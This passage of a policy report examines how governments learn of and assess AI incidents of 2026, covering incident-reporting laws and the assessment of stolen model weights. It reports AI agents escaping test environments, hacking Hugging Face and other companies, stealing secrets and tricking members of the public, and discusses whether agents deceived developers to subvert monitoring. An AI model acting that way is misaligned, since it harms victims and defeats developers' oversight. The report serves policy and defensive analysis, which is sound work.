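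OpenAI's 11-day delay is counted from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, to the alert on 19 July. Reuters had reported part of this delay by 25 July, when *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) summarised its finding that the agent had been free for a week before the company noticed. Counted from an earlier alert on 27 June, the delay was 22 days. OpenAI therefore had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face began, but did not recognise how serious the problem was until 19 July. To respond sooner, staff needed a rule for when to stop a test and someone who could see all the alerts together, rather than a better alarm.

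OpenAI quickly disclosed its responsibility for the breach, even though the law arguably didn't require a report. It took longer to disclose facts that reflected badly on its monitoring. The public learned about the 27 June alert 60 days after staff first dealt with it. Some of that delay was probably unavoidable, since investigators had to work out which old alerts were relevant.

Quick disclosure by one company can speed up detection at another. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found incidents that the organisations it reached had missed. Delayed disclosure can also deprive others of a useful warning. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity, most of it with an Anthropic model, in the week between Anthropic stopping its tests and publishing its findings. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether it privately warned AISI. A warning might not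 have changed AISI's plans, because AISI had allowed internet access deliberately, but it would have been a good reason to review those plans.

It is less clear when governments learned of these incidents. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, but didn't name the agencies. OpenAI's statement of 21 July and Anthropic's of 30 July don't mention notifying a government. AISI is a government body, but its public account doesn't give the date it told ministers.

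### Which facts came first, and who held the logs

People could usually stop the activity long before they could explain it. The table gives rough times from the first detection of an incident, by anyone involved:

| Fact | When it became known | Who held most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the activity had stopped on a particular system | Within hours | Whoever ran that system |
| Which systems the agents had reached | Hours for the first ones, weeks for a full list | The victim, the developer and other online services |
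| Whose models were responsible | Minutes at AISI, a week for the Hugging Face breach | Whoever ran the test |
| How many agents and incidents there were | Days at AISI, weeks at OpenAI and Anthropic | Whoever ran the test |
| What the models took to be real | Weeks, and still partly unsettled | Whoever had the transcripts and could rerun the model |

A first assessment would therefore have to rely mainly on facts about containment and affected systems. On 16 July, an assessor could reasonably have had high confidence that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion, but very low confidence about who was behind it and whether it would happen again.

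Hugging Face had to combine its own logs with logs recovered from the agents, and decode much of the material, to reconstruct what the intruder had done. A simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, so an early count could have been far too low. By 16 July Hugging Face had not traced the intruder to OpenAI from these records, and they couldn't show whether OpenAI's staff had seen earlier warnings. Government assessors with access only to Hugging Face would have had the same gaps.

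Developers can also set limits on access to their records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed no additional information important to their conclusions. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the discovery on 19 July, which an assessor would need to examine to judge whether OpenAI could prevent another incident.

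METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the incident periods. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators. These terms make it more likely that METR will find something Anthropic missed. But the agreement came weeks after the first disclosure, so an official who had to decide on the first evening would have had only Anthropic's own account.

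## Do reporting rules bring the facts to government in time?

Most of what the public knows about the incidents of summer 2026 comes from companies that chose to publish it. Reporting laws are meant to make disclosure mandatory. As of December 2026, a California law and the EU's AI Act require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

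These rules would rarely give an assessor any information on the first day. The state laws also have a large gap, because a developer whose model weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft until someone gets hurt.

### What developers must report, and when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

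The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition of an incident but shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. That period begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

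The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The duty has applied since August 2025, but WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

The deadlines in days come from a Code of Practice, not from the EU AI Act itself. Developers can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and most of the relevant companies have done so, according to the European Commission. The Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, as ALLAI's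 *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes for critical infrastructure.

| Rule | First report due | The clock starts when the developer | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |
| New York (from January) | 72 hours | determines or reasonably believes that an incident has happened | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The same as California |
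| Illinois (from January) | 72 hours | reasonably believes that an incident has happened | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Date, why it qualifies, short description |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | learns that its model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Timeline, harm, who is affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action, root cause |

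A developer could complete California's form without stating which systems the model reached or whether anyone had stopped it. The EU's list is much closer to what an assessor needs. Few developers could identify a root cause within five days, but the Code also requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

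Signatories to the Code also accept that evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice an incident, so they need to keep records beforehand. Hugging Face solved this problem partly by luck, when it recovered the intruding agents' own logs. The signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this principle will hold in practice.

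### Stolen weights, with nobody hurt yet

Suppose a developer discovers on Monday morning that someone has copied its newest model. Under all three state laws, unauthorised access to model weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The laws define three other kinds of incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event
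- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

None of these covers a human thief who hasn't yet used the model. Even if the thief used it to steal $900 million, these laws would not require the developer to report the incident as long as nobody was hurt.

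The 24-hour rule doesn't close the gap. It applies when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk to life, but a theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has injured someone, so the law, read literally, doesn't require an urgent warning before then. After an injury, the developer would still have to find out that the attacker had used its model, which could take weeks.

This fits poorly with the California law's stated aim of informing authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report model theft even if it has caused no harm. But deleting the injury condition would go too far, because the definition also covers unauthorised access and modification, so developers might have to report an employee who opened the wrong file. A duty to report any confirmed or reasonably suspected copying of the weights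 would be narrower and would still cover the case that worries officials most.

The EU rules do better. The Code gives the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cyber security breach, so a developer that discovered the theft on Monday would have until Saturday to report it. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could more easily argue that it doesn't have to report the theft, because the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and the theft may not have caused any such harm yet.

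### A model that breaks into a company during a test

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws arguably did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. The breach had caused no deaths or injuries and only limited financial loss, so only the rule on models that deceive their developers could have applied. That rule covers an incident only if it meets all three of the rule's conditions.

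First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions to obtain the answers to a test. This might count as deception, or the agents might have just used every available means to solve the task. That could depend on whether they tried to hide what they were doing, which the public didn't know in July.

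Second, the behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The breach arguably met this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in an environment meant to be closed and did not intend an attack on a real company.

Third, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest condition to meet, since a breach with little financial damage falls far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. The later finding that about 700 agents took part strengthens the case for reporting, but that number became public more than five weeks after OpenAI learned of the breach. A developer may therefore need a full investigation to find out whether it had to report the incident.

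The state laws cover deception of the model's developer, so they fit the other incidents of that summer even less well. Anthropic's models didn't have to deceive Anthropic to reach the companies they broke into, because a misunderstanding with a contractor had given them internet access. AISI's agents tried to trick members of the public, and the test controls were AISI's rather than the developer's. So a model that attacks a company through an open connection probably wouldn't trigger a report, though one that escapes from a locked test environment might.

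If an incident does qualify, the length of the deadline can matter a great deal. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that had been a reportable incident, New York's 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to report it by 8 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

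The EU's Code requires developers to report serious breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, which seems to cover a model that breaks into a company. But the EU AI Act's duties apply to models placed on the market, and one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased prototype. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

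OpenAI's reporting has been inconsistent. It filed one serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). But *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (Euractiv, September 2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI sent no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office already knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

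The AI Office can require developers to disclose more than they volunteer, but it has not yet done so quickly enough for an emergency. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report of 14 October that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The report came 12 weeks after OpenAI announced its involvement, although the office could not have compelled an answer before August.

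### What the US government gets voluntarily

The federal government has no equivalent reporting rule for frontier models. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing, and it contains no duty to report an incident.

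CAISI's parent agency already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not include every frontier developer.

Both arrangements could help an assessor who needs to know what a stolen model can do, because government testers may already have examined it. Neither appears to entitle officials to be told when something goes wrong, or to see the developer's logs afterwards. They may also miss the models that matter most. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), O'Brien urges the government to include models that companies keep for internal use. The prototype in the Hugging Face breach was not meant for release, so the 30-day period before release would never have begun.

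During an incident, the most useful part of the order may be its cyber security clearinghouse. The clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, is meant to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes. If thieves were using a stolen model to attack hospitals, those fixes could make the hospitals less vulnerable even if nobody knew who the thieves were. But AI companies can choose whether to take part, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for the clearinghouse.

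The government has sometimes gone beyond voluntary measures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials can therefore restrict a model in some circumstances, but an assessor would still need the developer's information to advise them on whether to do so.

### A 24-hour deadline

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes stricter rules. Before releasing a frontier AI system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

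For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help someone without cyber expertise attack critical infrastructure. If the developer then caught a user getting such help to attack an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack failed. This rule would give developers a reason to make as few claims as possible, so Ortega suggests that the agency could review each document and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

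The 24-hour limit is similar to rules in other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. Airlines must notify accident investigators immediately, and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism. These rules also cover near misses. In 2024, a nuclear operator reported that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was imminent.

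Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would probably have to report a stolen model within a day if its argument relied on safeguards that a thief could remove. But the proposal covers only systems that are already public, so it would not apply to a break-in by an unreleased model. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write the same kind of document for models they use internally. After the summer of 2026, leaving those models out would be hard to justify.

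### A bare notice first, details later

The main objection to a short deadline is that reporting takes time from the people trying to stop the incident. The engineers who can cut off an intruder are often the only ones who can explain what happened, and a company may want its lawyers to check every sentence. Early reports can also lack detail or be wrong. Three days after detecting the breach, Hugging Face could suggest only two kinds of attacker, and neither was correct. Ortega accepts that developers may struggle to understand an incident in detail within a day.

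Arnold and Llerena suggest a way around this. If a quick report would interfere with the response, the law could require only a simple notice at first. A fuller report would follow once the incident was over, or earlier if officials asked for it. A notice about a stolen model might be as short as this:

> At 09:40 today we found that an outsider may have copied the weights of our newest model. We have closed the route they used. We don't yet know whether the copy is complete. Our duty engineer can take your call now, and we will send an update by 18:00.

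Someone could read this over the phone in under a minute. It contains only facts of the kind that companies usually learned within hours in 2026. That would be enough for an assessor to open a file, give a provisional risk level with low confidence and tell the developer which question to answer first.

The fuller report needs a fixed deadline. Officials might never get a final report on a stolen model, since nobody can confirm that every copy is gone. California, Illinois and New York allow developers to amend their first report but don't require them to, although New York's new office can add requirements through regulation. The EU's four-week updates are mandatory but far too slow for an assessment that officials revise every day.

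Arnold and Llerena thought that many incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, might allow a more relaxed timetable. Facts that emerged later make the breach a weaker example of this. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, and on 29 July OpenAI found a version of the models still running. Early notice could have prompted other companies to check their systems sooner.

None of these deadlines starts until the developer notices the incident, which took Anthropic about seven months for its January break-in.

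### Who can pass a report on

A report can reach a government on time without reaching the people who need it. California's emergency office, for example, may know a lot about wildfires but would need outside help to judge what a stolen model can do.

In California, the office or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to the law's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security. Illinois has almost the same rule. Neither law requires officials to pass reports on, and neither lists other states or foreign governments as recipients. New York's office has more freedom because it may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion.

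Stricter limits apply to the summaries that large developers must regularly submit about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. California and Illinois restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and their rules for sharing incident reports don't mention the summaries. New York allows its office to share them. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing because the summaries are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility.

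All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws. This makes developers more willing to be frank, but it also means a hospital can't request a report to find out whether it is at risk, so someone in government has to decide to warn it.

Sharing between countries is even harder. The AI Office treats reports under the Code as confidential, and the Commission can't share them outside the EU without an agreement, which officials can't negotiate in one evening. Even if Britain signed one, AISI, whose staff may have tested the model in question, might not qualify because the AI Act allows such sharing only with regulatory authorities. In an emergency, it would probably be quicker to ask the developer to send the same short notice to every government that needs it.

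## How would a government assess the theft of model weights?

Suppose a developer tells a government AI institute that an outsider may have copied its newest model. The developer might be doing this voluntarily, since the American state laws don't require a report until the theft has injured someone. The assessor then has seven questions to answer:

| Question | Part of the assessment | Main evidence | Who holds it | When it could exist |
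|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a complete copy leave? | Hazard | Storage and network logs | Developer and its cloud provider | Hours to days |
| Which model and version? | Hazard | List of files on the affected system | Developer | Hours |
| Can the holder run it? | Context | Size of the model, hardware rentals | Developer, cloud companies | Hours for the requirements, weeks for signs of use |
| Who probably has it? | Exposure | Method of entry, intelligence, offers to sell | Developer, police, intelligence agencies | Days to years |
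| What can it do without safeguards? | Hazard | Earlier tests with safeguards off | Developer, government AI institutes | Hours if someone has tested it |
| How soon could harm follow? | Exposure and context | Answers to the earlier questions, reports of attacks | Assessors, cyber security agencies | A rough estimate on the first day |
| What can still be prevented? | Context | Which targets have unfixed flaws | Cyber security agencies, hospitals and other targets | Days |

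The times are estimates, based partly on how long similar facts took to emerge in the incidents of 2026. The order matters because a "no" to the first question makes most of the others unnecessary. But the assessor should start collecting evidence for all seven at once, since identifying the thief could take far longer than answering the other questions.

### Did a complete copy leave?

An assessor can test whether a full copy was possible during the first phone call. The size of a model is roughly its number of parameters (another word for its weights) multiplied by the number of bytes that store each one. Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. For a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each, on a connection of one gigabit per second:

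1 trillion × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 trillion bits

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

The table repeats the calculation for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026. Clark's *Import AI 465* gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The last column shows how many AI chips with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory it would take just to hold the weights.

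| Model | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2 | 350 GB | 47 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 |
| One trillion parameters | 1 | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 13 |
| Kimi K3, if compressed | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 2,800 GB | 6.2 hours | 37 minutes | 35 |

This arithmetic is more useful for ruling out a full copy than for confirming one. In half an hour on the slower connection, the intruder could have taken at most 225 GB. That is less than a quarter of the one-trillion-parameter model, and a fragment that small probably wouldn't work. Four hours would have been enough to take a full copy, but the intruder may have spent that time looking at something else. The developer's traffic records can narrow this down because they show how much data left.

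Developers often keep the same model in several formats, so the assessor should ask for the size of the smallest complete version on the affected system. The calculation covers only network transfers and wouldn't detect a copy taken on a storage device. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, but an institute that has the file sizes on record before an incident can do the calculation without waiting for an engineer to supply them.

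### Which model, and was it the weights at all?

The developer should be able to list the models on the affected system within hours. The list matters because a company may store its newest model, last year's model and a small experimental one together, and their risks differ widely. The list can also show that the system held no weights. Companies can lose several other things that people might mistake for the model in a hurried phone call.

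In April 2026, a handful of people in a private chat group began using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking capabilities, on the day the company announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) repeated Bloomberg's report that the group still had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems. The group was using the model on someone else's servers, so closing the right accounts would end the incident.

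A month earlier, Anthropic had accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Competitors could learn from the code, but nobody could use it to run Claude. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, combined this leak with a complaint that Chinese companies were extracting Claude's capabilities. Although the title refers to model theft, neither loss involved weights.

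The complaint about Chinese companies concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026, the NSA, an American intelligence agency, issued an advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies had used billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but called these campaigns malicious. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies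 responded to requests for comment.

Distillation creates a different hazard from theft, because the company doing it never holds the original weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that the resulting models don't match the full capabilities of the American ones. The distilled models may still lack the originals' safeguards. A Washington Examiner report on the memo, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), described foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks. An official who read that could easily assume someone had copied the weights.

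The amount of data that left won't always show whether someone stole the weights or collected the model's answers to train another model, which is called distillation. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts in one set of distillation campaigns. If each answer ran to 1,000 words, or about 6 kilobytes, the total would be 96 GB, as much as the weights of a fairly small model. But those answers left through the public service, a few pages at a time. Customers have no access to the storage that holds the weights, so the assessor should ask whether anyone got into it.

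### Can the holder run it?

To run a large model at a useful speed, whoever has the weights needs chips with enough memory to hold all of them, plus the text the model is working on. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips with 80 GB each, and in practice probably two servers with eight chips each. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the 16 chips would cost about $1,150 a day. A criminal group could afford that, though a hobbyist might not.

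*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, states that a stolen weight file gives its holder an immediate capability with no further research. It contrasts this with stolen know-how, such as a new training method, which is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. "Immediate" may be slightly too strong for a model with an unusual design, because thieves without the developer's software for running it would have to write their own. The assessor should therefore ask whether that software was on the same system as the weights.

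The developer can answer questions about the model's size and software in an hour or two. Evidence that someone is running the stolen copy would take longer to find and might never appear. Cloud companies can look for new customers who suddenly rent hardware that could run it, but many legitimate businesses rent the same hardware. A government or large company with its own servers wouldn't need to rent any.

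### Who probably has it?

In 2024, RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. It sorts potential thieves into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation:

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
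| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public techniques | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders belong in the third class despite having far less money, because they already have access.

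The 2026 report keeps these classes unchanged and extends the framework from weights to know-how. It lists 44 routes of attack, while Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* mentions 38 in the original. Irregular supplied Anthropic's test environments, and its chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report.

Judging attackers' capability by how many people they have looks outdated since the summer of 2026, when about 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A small group with capable agents might now carry out an operation that RAND would expect from a much larger group.

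A government couldn't conclude from a simple break-in that the thief was an amateur. RAND's experts thought that even hobbyists could exploit exposed passwords, wrong settings and careless former employees, but a state could use the same weaknesses. A sophisticated break-in would make an amateur less likely.

The developer's security level can also help identify the thief. RAND defines five levels, each meant to stop attackers of the matching class. If a developer at level 3 loses its weights, the thief was probably a state, or else some of the protections weren't working as described. The institute would need to find out which, because faulty protections may also put other models at risk.

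Who is at risk depends partly on who stole the weights. A criminal group might attack hospitals for ransom or sell access to others. An intelligence agency would more likely keep the copy secret, use it for spying and study it, since weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. A hobbyist or an angry employee might publish the weights, which would make them available to anyone. Officials shouldn't expect to identify the thief within three days. The September advisory covered almost two years of activity and named the companies, but said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

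### What can it do without safeguards?

Assessors should assume that a stolen copy will soon have no working safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of open-weight models.

The most relevant evidence therefore comes from tests with safeguards switched off. The developer will usually have some results, and AISI or CAISI may have tested the model before its release. Officials won't have time for new tests on the first evening. If nobody has suitable results, the capabilities of the developer's previous model are a reasonable minimum for what the stolen model can do.

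Officials would still have to interpret a model's test score. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. No defenders try to stop the attack, so a model that completes it might succeed against a badly run hospital but fail against a well-run one. Cost is unlikely to hold attackers back, since a long attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at list prices. A thief would pay for hardware instead, but probably wouldn't have to limit the number of attempts.

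### How soon could harm follow?

Earlier leaks give some idea of how quickly copies spread. The best-known leak was of LLaMA, a family of Meta models with up to 65 billion parameters. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the models to researchers who applied for access. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and users promptly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta filed takedown requests, but CyberScoop reported that the link had spread quickly and anyone could find the model.

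On 10 March, a programmer released llama.cpp, free software that let people run the smaller LLaMA models on ordinary computers. An assessor who had concluded a week earlier that few people had the hardware to run them would have had to revise that judgement.

An assessor shouldn't treat a theft as minor just because the company describes the stolen model as old. In January 2024, a model named "Miqu" appeared on 4chan. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The copy was a compressed version of an old Mistral model, but it equalled or beat the company's best open model in most early tests, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder.

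Intruders stole the models behind the image generator NovelAI in October 2022. Notices collected in the forum thread *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* suggest that NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, was still asking Google a month later to remove pages that distributed them.

These leaks became public quickly because someone wanted to share the models. Criminals or spies would have good reason to keep a copy to themselves, so the lack of a public download link is weak evidence that no theft took place. The leaks are also a poor guide to how much damage a stolen frontier model could do, because the leaked models were far worse at hacking than models from 2026. CFG's *Beyond the binary* similarly warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse to date as evidence that open-weight models are safe.

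A prepared criminal group might need a few days to get a stolen frontier model running and choose targets. A group that had to find hardware and write software might need several weeks. These estimates are guesses because there are no past cases to measure, and an assessor should label them as guesses.

### What can still be prevented?

The developer can stop a second theft by closing the route the thieves used, changing passwords and checking its other models. Most of the other useful work falls to other organisations. Cyber security agencies can find hospitals that run software with flaws the model is good at exploiting, and help fix them. Cloud companies and sites that host models can watch for the stolen copy if the developer gives them a way to recognise it. Takedown requests are worth sending if the copy becomes public, but the LLaMA case suggests that they will mainly inconvenience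 casual users.

Suspending the developer's own service wouldn't affect the stolen copy, and could make matters worse by taking the model away from people who are using it to find and fix flaws.

### A theft at 3, 24 and 72 hours

Suppose a developer discovers that an outsider got into the storage that holds its newest model. The model has one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and is good at finding software flaws. The institute assesses the chance that someone will use a stolen copy to disrupt at least ten hospitals in the next 30 days. All figures here are invented.

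**At 3 hours,** the developer has shut the intruder out and says the intruder had four hours of access over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Up to 1.8 terabytes could have been copied in that time, enough for the full set of weights. But the developer hasn't yet found the traffic records, and the assessors put the chance of a complete copy at 40%.

Nobody knows who the intruder is, but the assessors think a criminal group and an intelligence agency are equally likely. They estimate a 50% chance that criminals with the model would disrupt ten hospitals within the month, and a 10% chance that an intelligence agency would. The average is 30%, and there is a 40% chance that the intruder has the model, so the overall chance of disruption is 12%. They report a moderate risk with low confidence. The institute looks up its earlier tests of the model, and officials ask hospitals to install overdue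 security updates.

**After 24 hours**, the traffic records show that 1.05 terabytes, just over the size of the model, went from the storage system to an unknown outside address. The data could still be something else, or come from an interrupted transfer that started again, but the assessors now put the chance of a complete copy at 90%. The overall chance of an attack rises to 27%, and the risk level rises to high. Officials privately warn hospitals and allied governments, and name the software that needs fixing first.

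The assessors learned nothing new about the intruder in those 21 hours, but a single record from the developer more than doubled their estimate. If it had shown that only 200 GB had been transferred out, the risk would have fallen to low.

**At 72 hours,** file logs confirm that the intruder copied every part of the newest model. Police have also linked the outside address to a ransomware group, though the group may have rented it to someone else. The assessors now think there is a 75% chance that criminals have the copy, which raises the chance of an attack to 40%. They estimate that the hospitals could cut this to 20% by finishing their updates within a week.

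| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a complete copy | 40% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Chance of an attack if the copy is complete | 30% | 30% | 40%, or 20% with updates |
| Overall chance of an attack | 12% | 27% | 40%, or 20% with updates |
| Risk level | Moderate | High | High, or moderate with updates |
| Confidence in the likelihood | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate |
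| Main reason for the change | – | Traffic records | File logs, a link to a criminal group |

At 72 hours, the assessors are highly confident that the copy is complete but much less confident about who holds it, so their confidence in the overall likelihood is only moderate. They give two risk levels because the minister can still affect which one applies. A single rating of "high" would obscure that helping the slowest hospitals is now the most valuable measure.

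### Whether to warn before the facts are in

Had officials waited for the file logs before contacting any hospitals, the hospitals could have been exposed for longer. If hospitals need ten days to install the updates and the thieves need seven days to get the model running, warning the hospitals on the first day leaves them exposed for three days. Waiting 72 hours increases that to six.

If officials hesitate, they can't make up for the delay later by having the stolen copy switched off. This is a good reason for them to act on weaker evidence than they would normally accept.

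Acting early also has drawbacks. At three hours, the assessors thought it more likely than not that no complete copy existed. Rushed updates can break hospital systems, and thieves may read a public warning. Officials should therefore send the first message privately and ask hospitals to take steps they ought to take anyway. Officials can leave more disruptive measures, such as disconnecting systems, until they have seen the traffic records.

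Some officials might also question how much a theft matters if anyone will soon be able to download a model that is just as good. AISI's figures give this argument some support. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Catching up also takes less computing power as training methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

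On these figures, someone who steals a model on the day of its release has it without safeguards four to seven months before the public gets an equivalent. For a three-month-old model, the lead is one to four months. For an eight-month-old model, there may be no lead, and the theft adds little to the risk. Stealing an unreleased model gives the thief a longer lead, because the months before its release also count.

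The lag could be longer for the models that matter most. AISI saw an unusually large jump in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks open-weight models can score well on tests but generalise less well than closed ones. AISI tested only cyber skills, so its estimate of the lag doesn't apply to biology.

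Distillation may partly explain the short lag. The two open-weight models in AISI's study come from DeepSeek and Z.AI, and the September advisory accuses both companies of distilling American models. If American developers stop this, public models could take longer to catch up, and stolen weights would keep their value longer.

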